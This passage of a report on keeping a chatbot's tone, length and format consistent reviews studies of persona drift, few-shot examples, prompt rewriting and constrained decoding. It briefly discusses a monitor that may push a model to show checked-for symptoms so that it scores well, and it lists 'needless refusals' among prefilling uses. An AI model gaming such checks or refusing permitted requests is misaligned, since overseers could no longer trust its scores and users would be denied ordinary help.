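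These explanations are compatible, and each probably describes part of what happens. When the prompt has less influence, the model's habits and the conversation so far affect its responses more. How much each contributes in current commercial models is unknown.

### Realistic constraints over fifty turns

Fictional characters are very different from the rules a shop sets. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected 1,446 constraints from real chatbot conversations, such as avoiding all pronouns or making every response snarky. They dropped constraints that models tend to satisfy unprompted and those on which LLM judges disagreed. Simulated users then stated one or more constraints and asked 50 everyday questions in a row, and a judge model checked every reply.

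With a single constraint in the first message, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns. It fell by more than 11% even for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven models. With three constraints at the start, the average fall was 38%. When the user began with one constraint and added two more later, accuracy fell by 63%, partly because the model had to satisfy three constraints at the end and only one at the beginning.

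When the user replaced the constraint every ten turns, accuracy returned to about its original level each time, at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41. A model can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, and accuracy seems to depend on how much text has come since the instruction. However, accuracy fell faster after each replacement than it had after the first message, so the length of the conversation also had some effect.

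The test is limited evidence about a shop's system prompt, partly because the constraints came in the user's messages. When a conversation outgrew a model's reading limit, the test kept only the most recent part, so some models may no longer have had access to a constraint given at the start. A chat service can keep the system prompt when it trims old messages. In a separate check, the judge wrongly failed about 11.5% of compliant answers, which makes the accuracy levels too low but wouldn't by itself create a decline. Ten of the eleven models were open-weight, several of them small, and the largest commercial models might do better.

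### Repeating the persona

Repeating the instructions during a conversation, so that they stay recent, can reduce drift. Li and colleagues inserted the system prompt before some of the partner's messages, without the partner seeing it. Drift fell, especially in later rounds, but the repeated prompts took up a good deal of the model's context window and slightly lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced drift in the simulated users of a customer-service benchmark, though drift in those tests levelled off even without reminders.

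*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of such remedies. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms. The student talked about school with a friend, played by DeepSeek, who asked open questions. There were 25 conversations for each combination of the six conditions, four models and two symptom levels, or 1,200 in total. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each speaker.

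After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest stretch of conversation on 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3, without seeing the persona prompt. Their average ratings for each symptom were added to give a total score from 0 to 54.

One condition left the student alone. In the others, the student model received an extra message just before some of its replies:

- **Short reminder.** Two fixed sentences told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt and reflect it naturally.
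- **Full persona.** The message repeated the entire persona prompt.
- **Monitor's instruction.** A separate model read the persona, the latest four turns and the ratings, then wrote two to four sentences about what to correct.

The short reminder and the full persona each came in two versions. One followed a fixed schedule, with the message sent after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. The other was triggered by drift, with the message sent whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from the conversation's first rating. The monitor's instruction was always triggered by drift. Every message applied to one reply and was then removed from the conversation.

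| Condition | Typical number of messages | First score | Last score | Reduction in later drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, triggered by drift | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, triggered by drift | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
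| Monitor's instruction, triggered by drift | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All the remedies slowed the drift without stopping it. The percentages in the last column compare the rate of decline from the second rating onwards, because no message could have an effect before then. By that point, the student given no remedy had already lost roughly 8 of the 20 points it would lose in total. Over the whole conversation, the rating fell about a fifth less with short reminders, a third less with the full persona and 61% less with the monitor's instructions.

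Repeating the full persona worked better than the short reminder when Leins and colleagues pooled both symptom levels. When they looked only at students with moderate symptoms, they could not clearly distinguish the short reminder from no intervention. One hypothesis is that a short reminder may be enough to restore a vivid persona but too vague to restore a subtle one. If so, it would be better to repeat the whole description for a persona as unremarkable as "calm and plain-spoken".

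Waiting for drift before intervening led to more messages than the fixed schedule but gave no clear advantage, probably partly because the trigger can fire only after the persona has slipped. The trigger was also so sensitive that it fired at most opportunities. A better-tuned one might save some messages, but it would still require constant rating of the conversation, which a fixed schedule does not.

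The effect of each message was brief. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points between two ratings with no message in between. With a message in between, it fell by 0.55 points for the short reminder and rose by 0.82 for the full persona. This comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the intervals without a message include the steep decline at the start. Still, each message covered only one of the two student replies in the next rating. The study did not test attaching the persona to every reply, which a developer could do. Sending five messages on a fixed schedule instead of three helped only slightly by the end.

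All these remedies work from outside the model, so a company that rents its model can use them. Changing the model's attention or using reinforcement learning to make its persona more consistent would require deeper access.

### What the 87% measures

The monitor's success is less impressive because the judges rated the student on the same 18 symptoms that were listed in the monitor's input. The input included a table with a target and a current rating for each symptom. If the student had stopped fidgeting, the table showed a low rating for fidgeting, and the monitor could tell the student to fidget. A higher score from the judges could mean that the student had become more like the persona in general, or only that it was now mentioning the listed symptoms.

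Leins and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A fairer test would use one set of symptoms to write the corrections and a different set, or human readers, to score the result. Human readers could also judge whether a student who suddenly starts fidgeting when told to still sounds like a person.

The targets add to the problem because they came from the student's own ratings in the first four turns. The monitor was therefore set up to restore the early behaviour, whether or not it matched the persona prompt. The same four models served as student and judge, and DeepSeek was also the friend and the monitor.

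Unlike the other messages, the monitor's instructions were also specific, fitted the current topic, and drew on fresh ratings and a second model's reading of the conversation. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. A plain instruction such as "mention something you forgot today", sent on a fixed schedule, might have worked nearly as well.

Correcting replies to pass the test is sometimes what a developer wants. If the owner's rules are no exclamation marks and at most 80 words, a monitor that reports "your last reply had 97 words" helps the model follow them. The objection matters when the checklist is meant to measure something broader, such as whether the replies sound calm.

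### From a simulated student to a support assistant

Most of the differences between the shop's assistant and the simulated student make the assistant's persona easier to maintain. If drift is largely a return to a model's default manner, a "calm and plain-spoken" persona can't drift far because it is already close to that default, while a gruff mechanic would be about as prone to drift as the student. There is little direct evidence for this. Students with mild symptoms hardly drifted in Gonnermann-Müller's experiment, but their ratings were already so close to zero that they could hardly fall. Leins and colleagues did not include such personas.

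An assistant also has more chances to show its persona. It can be plain-spoken in every reply, whatever the subject, whereas a student who has described one lost worksheet may have nothing new to say about attention. Some of the fall in the student's score may reflect the topic of conversation, and that part wouldn't carry over to an assistant.

On the other hand, customers want practical help, and in the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, personas faded faster when users wanted that kind of help. A customer who writes long, excitable messages also gives the assistant a style to imitate. The neutral friend in the student experiments was designed to avoid this.

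Most support conversations are short. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used conversations of 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. But a persona can still fade in a short conversation. The untreated students in Leins's experiment declined fastest between the first and second ratings, within their first four replies.

The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often the shop's prompt will fail. Repeating the prompt is easier to carry over to the shop, because it adds little text and SEQUOR found the same benefit from recent instructions when the constraints were ordinary ones. The owner could have the chat software add the full five-sentence prompt again every few replies, without waiting for signs of drift. To see whether this helps, the owner could run the same long test conversations with and without the repetition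 and compare the tenth replies with the first.

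## Do examples and rewritten instructions make responses more consistent?

Besides repeating the system prompt, the bicycle shop's owner could add a few sample replies to it or rewrite its instructions. Either change can bring the assistant's replies much closer to what the owner wants, but the effect varies a lot between tasks and models, and some changes make them worse.

### What a model picks up from an example

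Suppose the owner wants to show what "calm and plain-spoken" means and adds this sample reply to a customer with squealing brakes:

> Squealing usually means dirt or oil on the rims. You can wipe them with rubbing alcohol and a clean rag, then try the brakes again. If they still squeal, the pads are probably worn, and we can fit new ones while you wait. When did you last change them?

The sample reply shows things that are tedious to describe, such as how much sympathy to offer (none) and how soon to get to the likely cause. It is also 47 words long and offers a repair, and the prompt doesn't specify which of these features matter. After three such samples, the assistant may keep its replies near 47 words when a customer needs 80, or offer new brake pads to someone with a flat tyre.

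A model can even copy an example word for word. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes a translation model that repeated the translation from one of its examples instead of translating the new sentence. The example and the sentence shared only the word "Iraq". This model was trained on sentences paired with closely similar examples, so copying had presumably often worked. A second model, trained on a mix of similar and unrelated examples, translated the sentence.

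General chat models are probably less prone to this, but Anthropic still recommends examples that resemble real use and differ from one another. It also suggests putting them in labelled tags so the model can distinguish them from instructions. The shop's samples should therefore vary in length and subject, and at least one should not try to sell anything.

### Length and format, with and without examples

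*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* compared prompts with and without one example of the right length. Three small models summarized government reports and wrote biographies, with targets of 100 to 400 words. The figures show how many words they missed the target by, on average:

| Model | Summaries, no example | Summaries, one example | Biographies, no example | Biographies, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
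| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 104 | 28 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 141 | 55 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 51 | 52 | 29 |

With the example, all three models got worse at summaries, but two got better at biographies. When the target for a biography was in tokens instead of words, the example helped all three, and Qwen3-8B's average error fell from 79 tokens to 28. An example may be more useful for token targets because few texts come with a token count, so a model can infer little from the number alone.

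The decline on summaries may come from the amount of text an example adds, since a sample summary probably came with the long report it summarized. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found that extra length alone can hurt performance. On reasoning problems, repeating one good example eventually lowered performance below the baseline. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) similarly found that Gemini 1.5 Pro made more format errors with hundreds of examples than with eight.

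Results for format are just as mixed. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 open models multiple-choice questions and told them to respond with only the label of the right option. Answers had to match the label exactly, so a correct choice written in the wrong form scored nothing. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, average accuracy was 63% when the labels were ordinary numbers, 42% when they were letters and 33% when they were Roman numerals. Adding three examples in the right form produced no significant overall gain, but individual models changed a great deal. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 27 points with letters and lost 14 with numbers.

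Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, varied the number of examples. Five models sorted 200 news articles into four categories and had to respond with only the category name. The scores are F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned articles and has a maximum of 1:

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
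| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

One example greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B's score, but eight removed nearly all of the gain. Llama 3.3 70B had the best score of the five models without examples, and scored lower whenever examples were added. One possible reason is that one or two examples can't cover all four categories, so they might bias a model towards the categories they show. That wouldn't explain why eight examples still lowered its score. Part of the decline in the original results occurred because the program that read the answers failed on longer ones. Fixing it raised Llama 3.3 70B's scores by up to 206%, and the table gives the corrected figures.

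The remaining decline is probably real, because *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) also found that Llama 3.3 70B did worse with examples on both tasks it covered. Across the models in that study, examples raised accuracy by 23.9 points on news articles but only 3.4 on legal text. An owner can't assume that examples will help with one task because they helped with another.

Stronger models still learn from examples when the instructions leave something out. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Terra on sequences of fruit names that followed an unstated rule. The instruction told the model only to complete the pattern. With 32 examples and no reasoning, it got more than 80% right. The shop's ban on bullets doesn't need examples because five words state it completely, but tone is harder to describe in full,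 so examples are more likely to help with it.

### Imitating a voice

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested whether models could write like 400 real people. Each model received a summary of something a person had written and had to write the full text, either with no other help or with five samples of that person's writing. Programs trained to recognize the authors then picked the five likeliest candidates for each result. The table shows how often the right person was among them:

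| Type of text | GPT-4o, no samples | GPT-4o, five samples | The person's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 28.6% | 59.7% | 79.8% |
| Blog posts | 17.2% | 39.4% | 95.5% |
| Forum posts | 18.8% | 27.1% | 89.7% |

Samples clearly helped, but GPT-4o's blog and forum posts were still far from the originals. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference, so the owner would gain more from choosing three good replies than from pasting in thirty.

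When the samples were on the same topic as the new text, the average recognition rate for emails across three models fell from 69% to 36%, but a separate measure based on features of style fell only from 72% to 70%. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show too little of a writer's range. The recognition programs rely partly on subject matter, though, so the same-topic samples may have done little harm to the style itself.

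The bigger limitation for a developer is that the prompts without samples also lacked any description of the person's style, so the experiment shows only that samples are better than nothing. A fair test for the shop would compare three sample replies with a careful description of the same voice, and would send each message several times. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, as did Dwivedi and Soni, so their results show whether examples bring replies closer to a target but show little about how much repeated replies differ.

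### Two kinds of advice from one company

Anthropic's general guide of late 2026 still strongly recommends examples for format, tone and structure. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, seemed to advise the opposite in July. In the interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar said that removing examples from the tool's system prompt had been "extremely helpful", because the newest models were more creative than the examples. Three days later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported that the team had cut more than 80% of that prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

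The two pieces of advice mostly concern different tasks. The July article's warning about examples concerns tools, the programs that a coding agent can run to search files or keep a to-do list. A sample use of a tool can make the model less likely to try others that would work better. The team now relies more on the tool's design. For instance, its to-do tool accepts only three statuses (pending, in progress and completed), which suggests how to use it without a demonstration.

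Shihipar complains that examples narrow the range of things a coding agent tries. That narrowing is useful to anyone who wants consistent replies, such as a shop that wants every customer to hear the same voice.

The model matters too. Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, told Willison that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. But this can't explain the whole difference. Shihipar named Claude Opus 4.8 as one of the models that led to the cut, yet Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* recommends examples of suitably concise writing, which it says tend to work better than telling the model what to avoid.

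The 80% cut is also weak evidence about examples in particular, because the team changed so much else. It deleted rules, removed repeated instructions and moved some guidance into files that the model opens only when needed. One old rule for Claude was to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. The new rule is to match the comments, naming and idiom of the surrounding code, so the user's own files in effect became the example.

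Wu said the rules were softened because some were right only about 90% of the time. An instruction to always test changes to a web page, for example, makes sense for a new menu but wastes time on a one-word correction. OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.5, recommending words such as "always" and "never" only for requirements that have no exceptions. It also warns that prompts written for older models often prescribe too many steps. *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding tool, reports that leaner prompts raised scores by 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66% in the company's internal tests. Those figures are second-hand and, like Anthropic's, concern coding.

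Length instructions also need review when the model changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to reconsider lines like "be concise", since GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely by default. The owner would keep the 80-word limit, because it is a real requirement for every reply, but might drop a vaguer "keep it very short" that was added to restrain an earlier model.

### The word limit that made Claude Code worse

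Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, wrote more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls (the steps in which the model runs a program) to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the prompt line passed several weeks of internal tests and shipped with the model on April 16. Users had been complaining about Claude Code since March, and engineers investigating the complaints removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. They used a broader set of evaluations than in the earlier tests, and one showed that the line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

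A word limit in a chat removes text that only the customer would have read, but a limit between tool calls also removes text that the model itself would have used. For example, a note that a test fails only when a list is empty, and that an earlier fix didn't help, can guide the model's next ten steps. Under a 25-word limit, the model may leave out half of that note. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, which fits this explanation, but the company published no test of the mechanism. The limit on final responses could do more direct harm by cutting details that the user needed.

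The risk is smaller for the bicycle shop, since most questions need only one reply and no tools. But an assistant that looks up orders and stock before answering produces the same kind of working text, so the owner should apply the 80-word limit only to what the customer sees.

The incident also shows why a developer should test each line separately. Anthropic attributes the damage to the line in combination with other prompt changes. When several changes ship at once, a gain from one can hide a loss from another in the total score. Removing one line and rerunning the tests, which engineers call an ablation, can expose the harmful one. But if two lines give the same instruction, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless even though removing both would change the responses.

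Small losses are hard to detect even with a good method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new line in the system prompt lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%. If the developer tests each version on its own set of 100 tasks, chance alone will typically move the difference by about 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need roughly 2,900 tasks per version. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number, but a dozen trial messages will reveal only very large drops.

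The tests must also include the kind of task that a prompt change makes worse. Weeks of testing found nothing in April because the evaluations were too narrow, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about July's "no measurable loss". Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and releases riskier changes gradually. Wu told Willison that the team still isn't fully confident in its prompt changes. The team turns common complaints into new tests, such as one for Claude Code's habit of finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. The shop's owner could do the same on a small scale by saving every customer message that got a bad reply and rerunning them all whenever a line of the prompt changes.

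### Letting another model rewrite the prompt

A developer can automate this cycle of testing and rewriting. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) built AloLab, which starts from a simple hand-written prompt. The model under test answers a set of problems, and a program checks the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the results, describes the recurring failures and rewrites the prompt to fix them. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps whichever of the four prompts did best on a separate set of problems.

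The test used school-level math problems. Each model had to return a JSON object with its reasoning in one field and its answer in another, and an output was usable only if the answer was right and a program could read the JSON. These are the shares of usable outputs on 1,319 new problems:

| Model | Hand-written prompt | After AloLab (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 84.2% |
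| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 95.2% |

The two zeros have a trivial cause. The program could not read the JSON objects from Gemma and GPT-4o because both models wrapped every object in a Markdown code fence, a pair of marker lines that make a chat window display text as code. Sonnet detected the pattern and wrote an instruction to output only the raw object, which solved the problem.

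A program that ignored the fences would also have solved the problem. When Galeone and colleagues extracted the answers despite the fences, 88.4% of Gemma's and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were correct under the original prompt, slightly more than the usable share after AloLab. A developer who had read one reply would have spotted the fence. Galeone and colleagues meant the hand-written prompt to represent what someone might write before seeing any output, so part of AloLab's advantage comes from using the model's output.

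For harder problems, the original prompt suggested LaTeX, a notation for mathematics that uses many backslashes. A backslash has a special meaning in JSON, so Llama's answers often made the whole JSON object unreadable. Sonnet told Llama to write answers in plain text, such as "sqrt(5)", instead of asking it to handle the backslashes correctly. The share of readable outputs rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of usable outputs rose from 8.5% to 39%.

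Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, also changed what the model had to do. Their prompt makes it write countdown markers along with the text, which gives it the running count that models normally lack. On one set of requests, GPT-4.1's strict compliance with length instructions rose from under 30% to over 95%. The method needs no example or training, but the model has to generate all the markers, and software has to delete them before a customer sees the reply. Both rewrites may have helped so much because they did more than rephrase a rule.

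Automatic rewriting is unreliable. One of AloLab's five runs with Qwen went wrong after the first rewrite and ended up doing no better than the hand-written prompt. On the harder problems, two of Qwen's five runs produced almost no usable output. When Galeone and colleagues replaced Sonnet with the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, Llama's average fell from 84% to 61%, and three of the five runs finished below 50%. Five runs took between 5,000 and 10,000 calls to the model under test, though using the finished prompt requires no extra calls.

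The approach also depends on being able to score the responses. For tone, an LLM judge would have to provide the score, and AloLab would then search for the wording the judge scored highest, so the owner would still need to read the results.

### Writing the opening words

Prefilled responses, in which the developer writes the first words of a reply, gave firmer control over how it began. If those words are "Your chain", the reply can't open with "Great question!" An opening brace makes JSON very likely, because few other replies start that way. But only the prefilled words are guaranteed. The model samples the rest as usual, so the reply can still turn into a list or run to 95 words.

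Anthropic ended support for this with Claude 4.6, explaining that models now follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need it. Prefilling also fits awkwardly with models that reason first, because the developer's words would fix the start of the answer before the reasoning had happened, though Anthropic doesn't mention this. It suggests a replacement for each common use:

| What developers used prefilling for | Suggested replacement |
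|---|---|
| Forcing JSON or a fixed set of labels | Structured outputs, which enforce a schema, or a tool that accepts only those labels |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to respond without preamble |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes where the reply stopped |
| Reminding the model of its instructions in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's turn |
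| Avoiding needless refusals | A clearly worded request |

Developers can still insert assistant messages earlier in a conversation, so the owner could present the squealing-brakes reply as one the assistant had already written instead of as a sample in the system prompt.

Most of the replacements for prefilling are weaker because they are only instructions. Structured outputs are stronger because an enforced schema restricts every token until the JSON object is complete, while a prefilled brace fixed only one character.

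## Can constrained decoding guarantee a format, and does it harm the answer?

Structured outputs rely on constrained decoding, in which software outside the model blocks every token that would break a formal rule. A finished reply therefore cannot break the rule, but researchers disagree about whether the blocking makes answers worse.

### From a schema to a mask

Suppose the bicycle shop's booking software needs to know how long a repair will take, and can read only a JSON object with one numeric field, such as `{"minutes": 45}`. The developer writes a schema that requires the reply to be an object with a numeric field called "minutes" and no other fields. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) uses a similar one-field schema to explain the method.

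First, software converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building valid text out of smaller parts. For whole numbers, two rules are enough:

> reply → { "minutes" : number }
>
> number → digit, or digit followed by number

The second rule refers to itself, so it covers 5, 45 and 450.

Before each token, a program called a parser compares the text so far with the grammar and finds every token that could come next. At the start, only tokens that begin with an opening brace qualify. After `{"min`, the reply can continue only with `utes` or the first part of it. A single token may contain several of the grammar's symbols, such as a brace and a quotation mark, so the software has to determine whether each token in the vocabulary fits.

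*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes masking, in which the software gives every token that would break the required format a score of minus infinity. Softmax turns this score into a probability of exactly zero, which no prompt can achieve.

The remaining probabilities must add up to 1 again, so each one is divided by their total:

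q(t) = p(t) / Z if token t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for the token and Z is the sum of p over all the allowed tokens. With invented numbers, the first step might look like this:

| First token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 55% | 0% |
| Code fence | 20% | 0% |
| `{` | 20% | 80% |
| `{"` | 5% | 20% |

The system then draws a token as usual and computes a new mask for the next one. It also blocks the token that ends the reply until the closing brace is in place. With the mask, this model always starts correctly, instead of a quarter of the time.

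Early constrained decoding systems were slow because they checked the whole vocabulary before every token. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that a JSON constraint slowed a current serving program by 5% to 21%, though it had predicted that speed would fall by at least half. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a method that, after some preparation for each grammar, runs nearly as fast as unconstrained generation.

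### What providers guarantee

Masking requires access to the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), OpenAI's service didn't provide them in 2023, so developers couldn't use masking with its models. Later that year, OpenAI introduced JSON mode, which makes its models produce valid JSON more reliably but doesn't guarantee particular fields.

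In August 2024 OpenAI added masking to its service under the name Structured Outputs. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, an older model, gpt-4-0613, matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A newer model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand schemas, matched it 93% of the time without masking and 100% with it.

OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, lists the feature as available on the company's latest models and on older ones back to GPT-4o, and recommends it over JSON mode wherever possible. Google and Anthropic have equivalents. Developers who run their own models can use free software such as Outlines and XGrammar.

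The guarantee has exceptions. A model can still refuse an unsafe request, and OpenAI marks such replies as refusals so that software can detect them. A reply can also hit the token cap partway through a JSON object, which leaves the JSON invalid. The grammar doesn't prevent this because it doesn't limit how long a text field can be.

Providers also support only part of the JSON Schema standard and can reject a schema that is too complex. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *ExtractBench*, where they asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to extract data from 35 PDF documents. When the schema was in the prompt, 51% of the 210 outputs were valid, compared with only 37% when they used the providers' structured modes, which are supposed to guarantee validity.

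Most of the drop came from résumés. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, although the models had produced 26 valid outputs when the schema was only in the prompt. For company filings, whose schema has 369 fields, the models produced no valid output with either method. A rejected schema is easy to notice before deployment because the first request fails.

Where providers accepted the schema, the results were mixed. With the constraint, the share of fields GPT-5 extracted correctly rose from 0% to 32.3% on research papers but fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that the constraint may compete with the document for the model's attention. The fall could also have a simpler explanation. They counted every field of an invalid output as wrong, so two invalid outputs among the ten credit agreements would be enough to produce it.

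### Valid JSON, wrong values

A reply of `{"minutes": 450}` satisfies the shop's schema even if the repair takes 45 minutes. The booking software would accept it and reserve seven and a half hours.

This sort of error is common. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema to fill in. The sources were encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meetings, all converted to text. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. GPT-5.4's output was valid 99.3% of the time, yet only 47% of its records were right in every field. In one case, a meeting transcript gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35".

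The marking was so strict that some of these errors would do no harm. An answer of "United States" scored zero where the answer key had "American", and so did a list with the right items in the wrong order.

Enforcing the schema, rather than only including it in the prompt as in the main test, made little difference to how many values were correct. On the 115 meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct values rose from 23.7% to 27.0%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 18.0% to 17.3%. Oddly, GPT-5.4's share of valid outputs also fell, from 86.9% to 80.8%, possibly because the 2,048-token cap cut some outputs short.

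Ferguson and colleagues found an even wider gap for sports results, where 90% of outputs were valid but the models passed only 12.5% of the field checks. The 12.5% figure exaggerates the problem, because a whole list of athletes could fail because of its structure even when most of its values were right.

The most serious version of this error is a well-formed tool call that should not be made at all. In the tool-call tests in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Mistral 7B always produced valid JSON when a call was needed, but when no available tool suited the request, it called one anyway 54% of the time. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, a schema will ensure that the refund request has an order number and an amount, but not that the customer is owed a refund.

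A tighter schema can rule out some wrong values. The shop could limit "minutes" to between 5 and 240, which would block 450 but not a wrong value within that range, such as 45 for a job that takes 90.

### What a grammar can express

Most of the shop's original instructions concern ordinary text, and a grammar can enforce some of them. For example, it can forbid lines that start with a bullet mark and allow only one question mark, at the very end.

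Constrained decoding can also set a length. A rule for "at most 80 words" defines a word as a run of characters between spaces and allows 1 to 80 of them. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used a constraint of this kind to require answers of exactly four letters.

A mask that enforces a word limit can still cut a reply off mid-sentence, because it does nothing until the model reaches the limit and then leaves almost no choice. If the assistant is in the middle of a sentence at the 80th word, the only valid continuation is a question mark, and the customer reads "Then loosen the cable and check whether the?" A verifier would pass that reply because it has 80 words, no bullets and one question mark at the end. The owner would still need to put the limit in the prompt, so that the model usually finishes before the mask takes effect. A shop that rents its model may not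 be able to use such a mask anyway, since the provider decides which rules its service accepts.

Constrained decoding cannot guarantee tone. A grammar defines which sequences of characters are valid, and nobody can specify all the sequences that are calm. A fixed grammar also cannot adapt to the customer's message. "Your chain is worn. Replace it." might suit a customer who asked for a quick verdict and offend one who has just described a crash, but the grammar must either accept it in both conversations or reject it in both.

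The owner could ban particular words, but the model can often express the same thing in others, so a shop that bans a list of rude words would probably still get some rude replies. In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues, models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the mask blocked those two words and allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", Qwen3.5-4B still classified 85.8% of the reviews correctly, down from 94.6%.

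### Masking changes which replies are likely

Masking checks whether each token is valid when it is chosen, but doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach a valid ending afterwards. This can distort the choice between valid replies.

In an invented example, a reply starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. Without constraints, the model reaches a valid ending 10% of the time after A and every time after B. A developer could mask the invalid tokens, or let the model write freely and discard the invalid replies.

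| Reply | Left alone | With masking | Discarding invalid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A, valid | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| Starts with A, invalid | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts with B, valid | 40% | 40% | 87% |

Both tokens are valid at the first step, so masking doesn't change their probabilities and 60% of replies start with A. The mask then forces those replies to end in ways the model would seldom have chosen. Discarding invalid replies instead would remove 90% of those that start with A, so A's share of the remaining replies would be 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or 13%.

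For the shop, A could be "Try the following:", which nearly always leads to a list. With bullets masked, the assistant would still write that opening and then have to continue in prose. If the software instead discarded replies with bullets, most of the remaining replies would open differently.

The last column preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid replies. To get the same result without discarding any replies, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would then complete a valid reply. In the example, this gives A a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 and B a weight of 0.4 × 1. Computing that chance exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, which is impractical for real text.

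In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs to predict from the parser's current state and the candidate token whether the output will be valid. On formulas and database queries, outputs corrected with these predictions were on average four to five times closer to the ideal distribution than masked ones, by a standard measure of distance. The correction added at most 25% to the running time, whereas a method based on repeated sampling was up to 20 times slower than masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask in place.

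### A proof that masking can't hurt

Distorting a model's probabilities doesn't necessarily make its answers worse. The effect on accuracy has been disputed since 2024, when *Let Me Speak Freely?*, by Tam and colleagues, reported that models did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned freely. dottxt, the company that develops Outlines, replied that the comparison was unfair. Later critics attributed the gap to differences between the prompts.

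Nguyen and colleagues side with the critics and offer a proof. Suppose the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning are all fixed, and only the final answer remains to be written. Let P(correct) be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without a mask. With the mask, it becomes

P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

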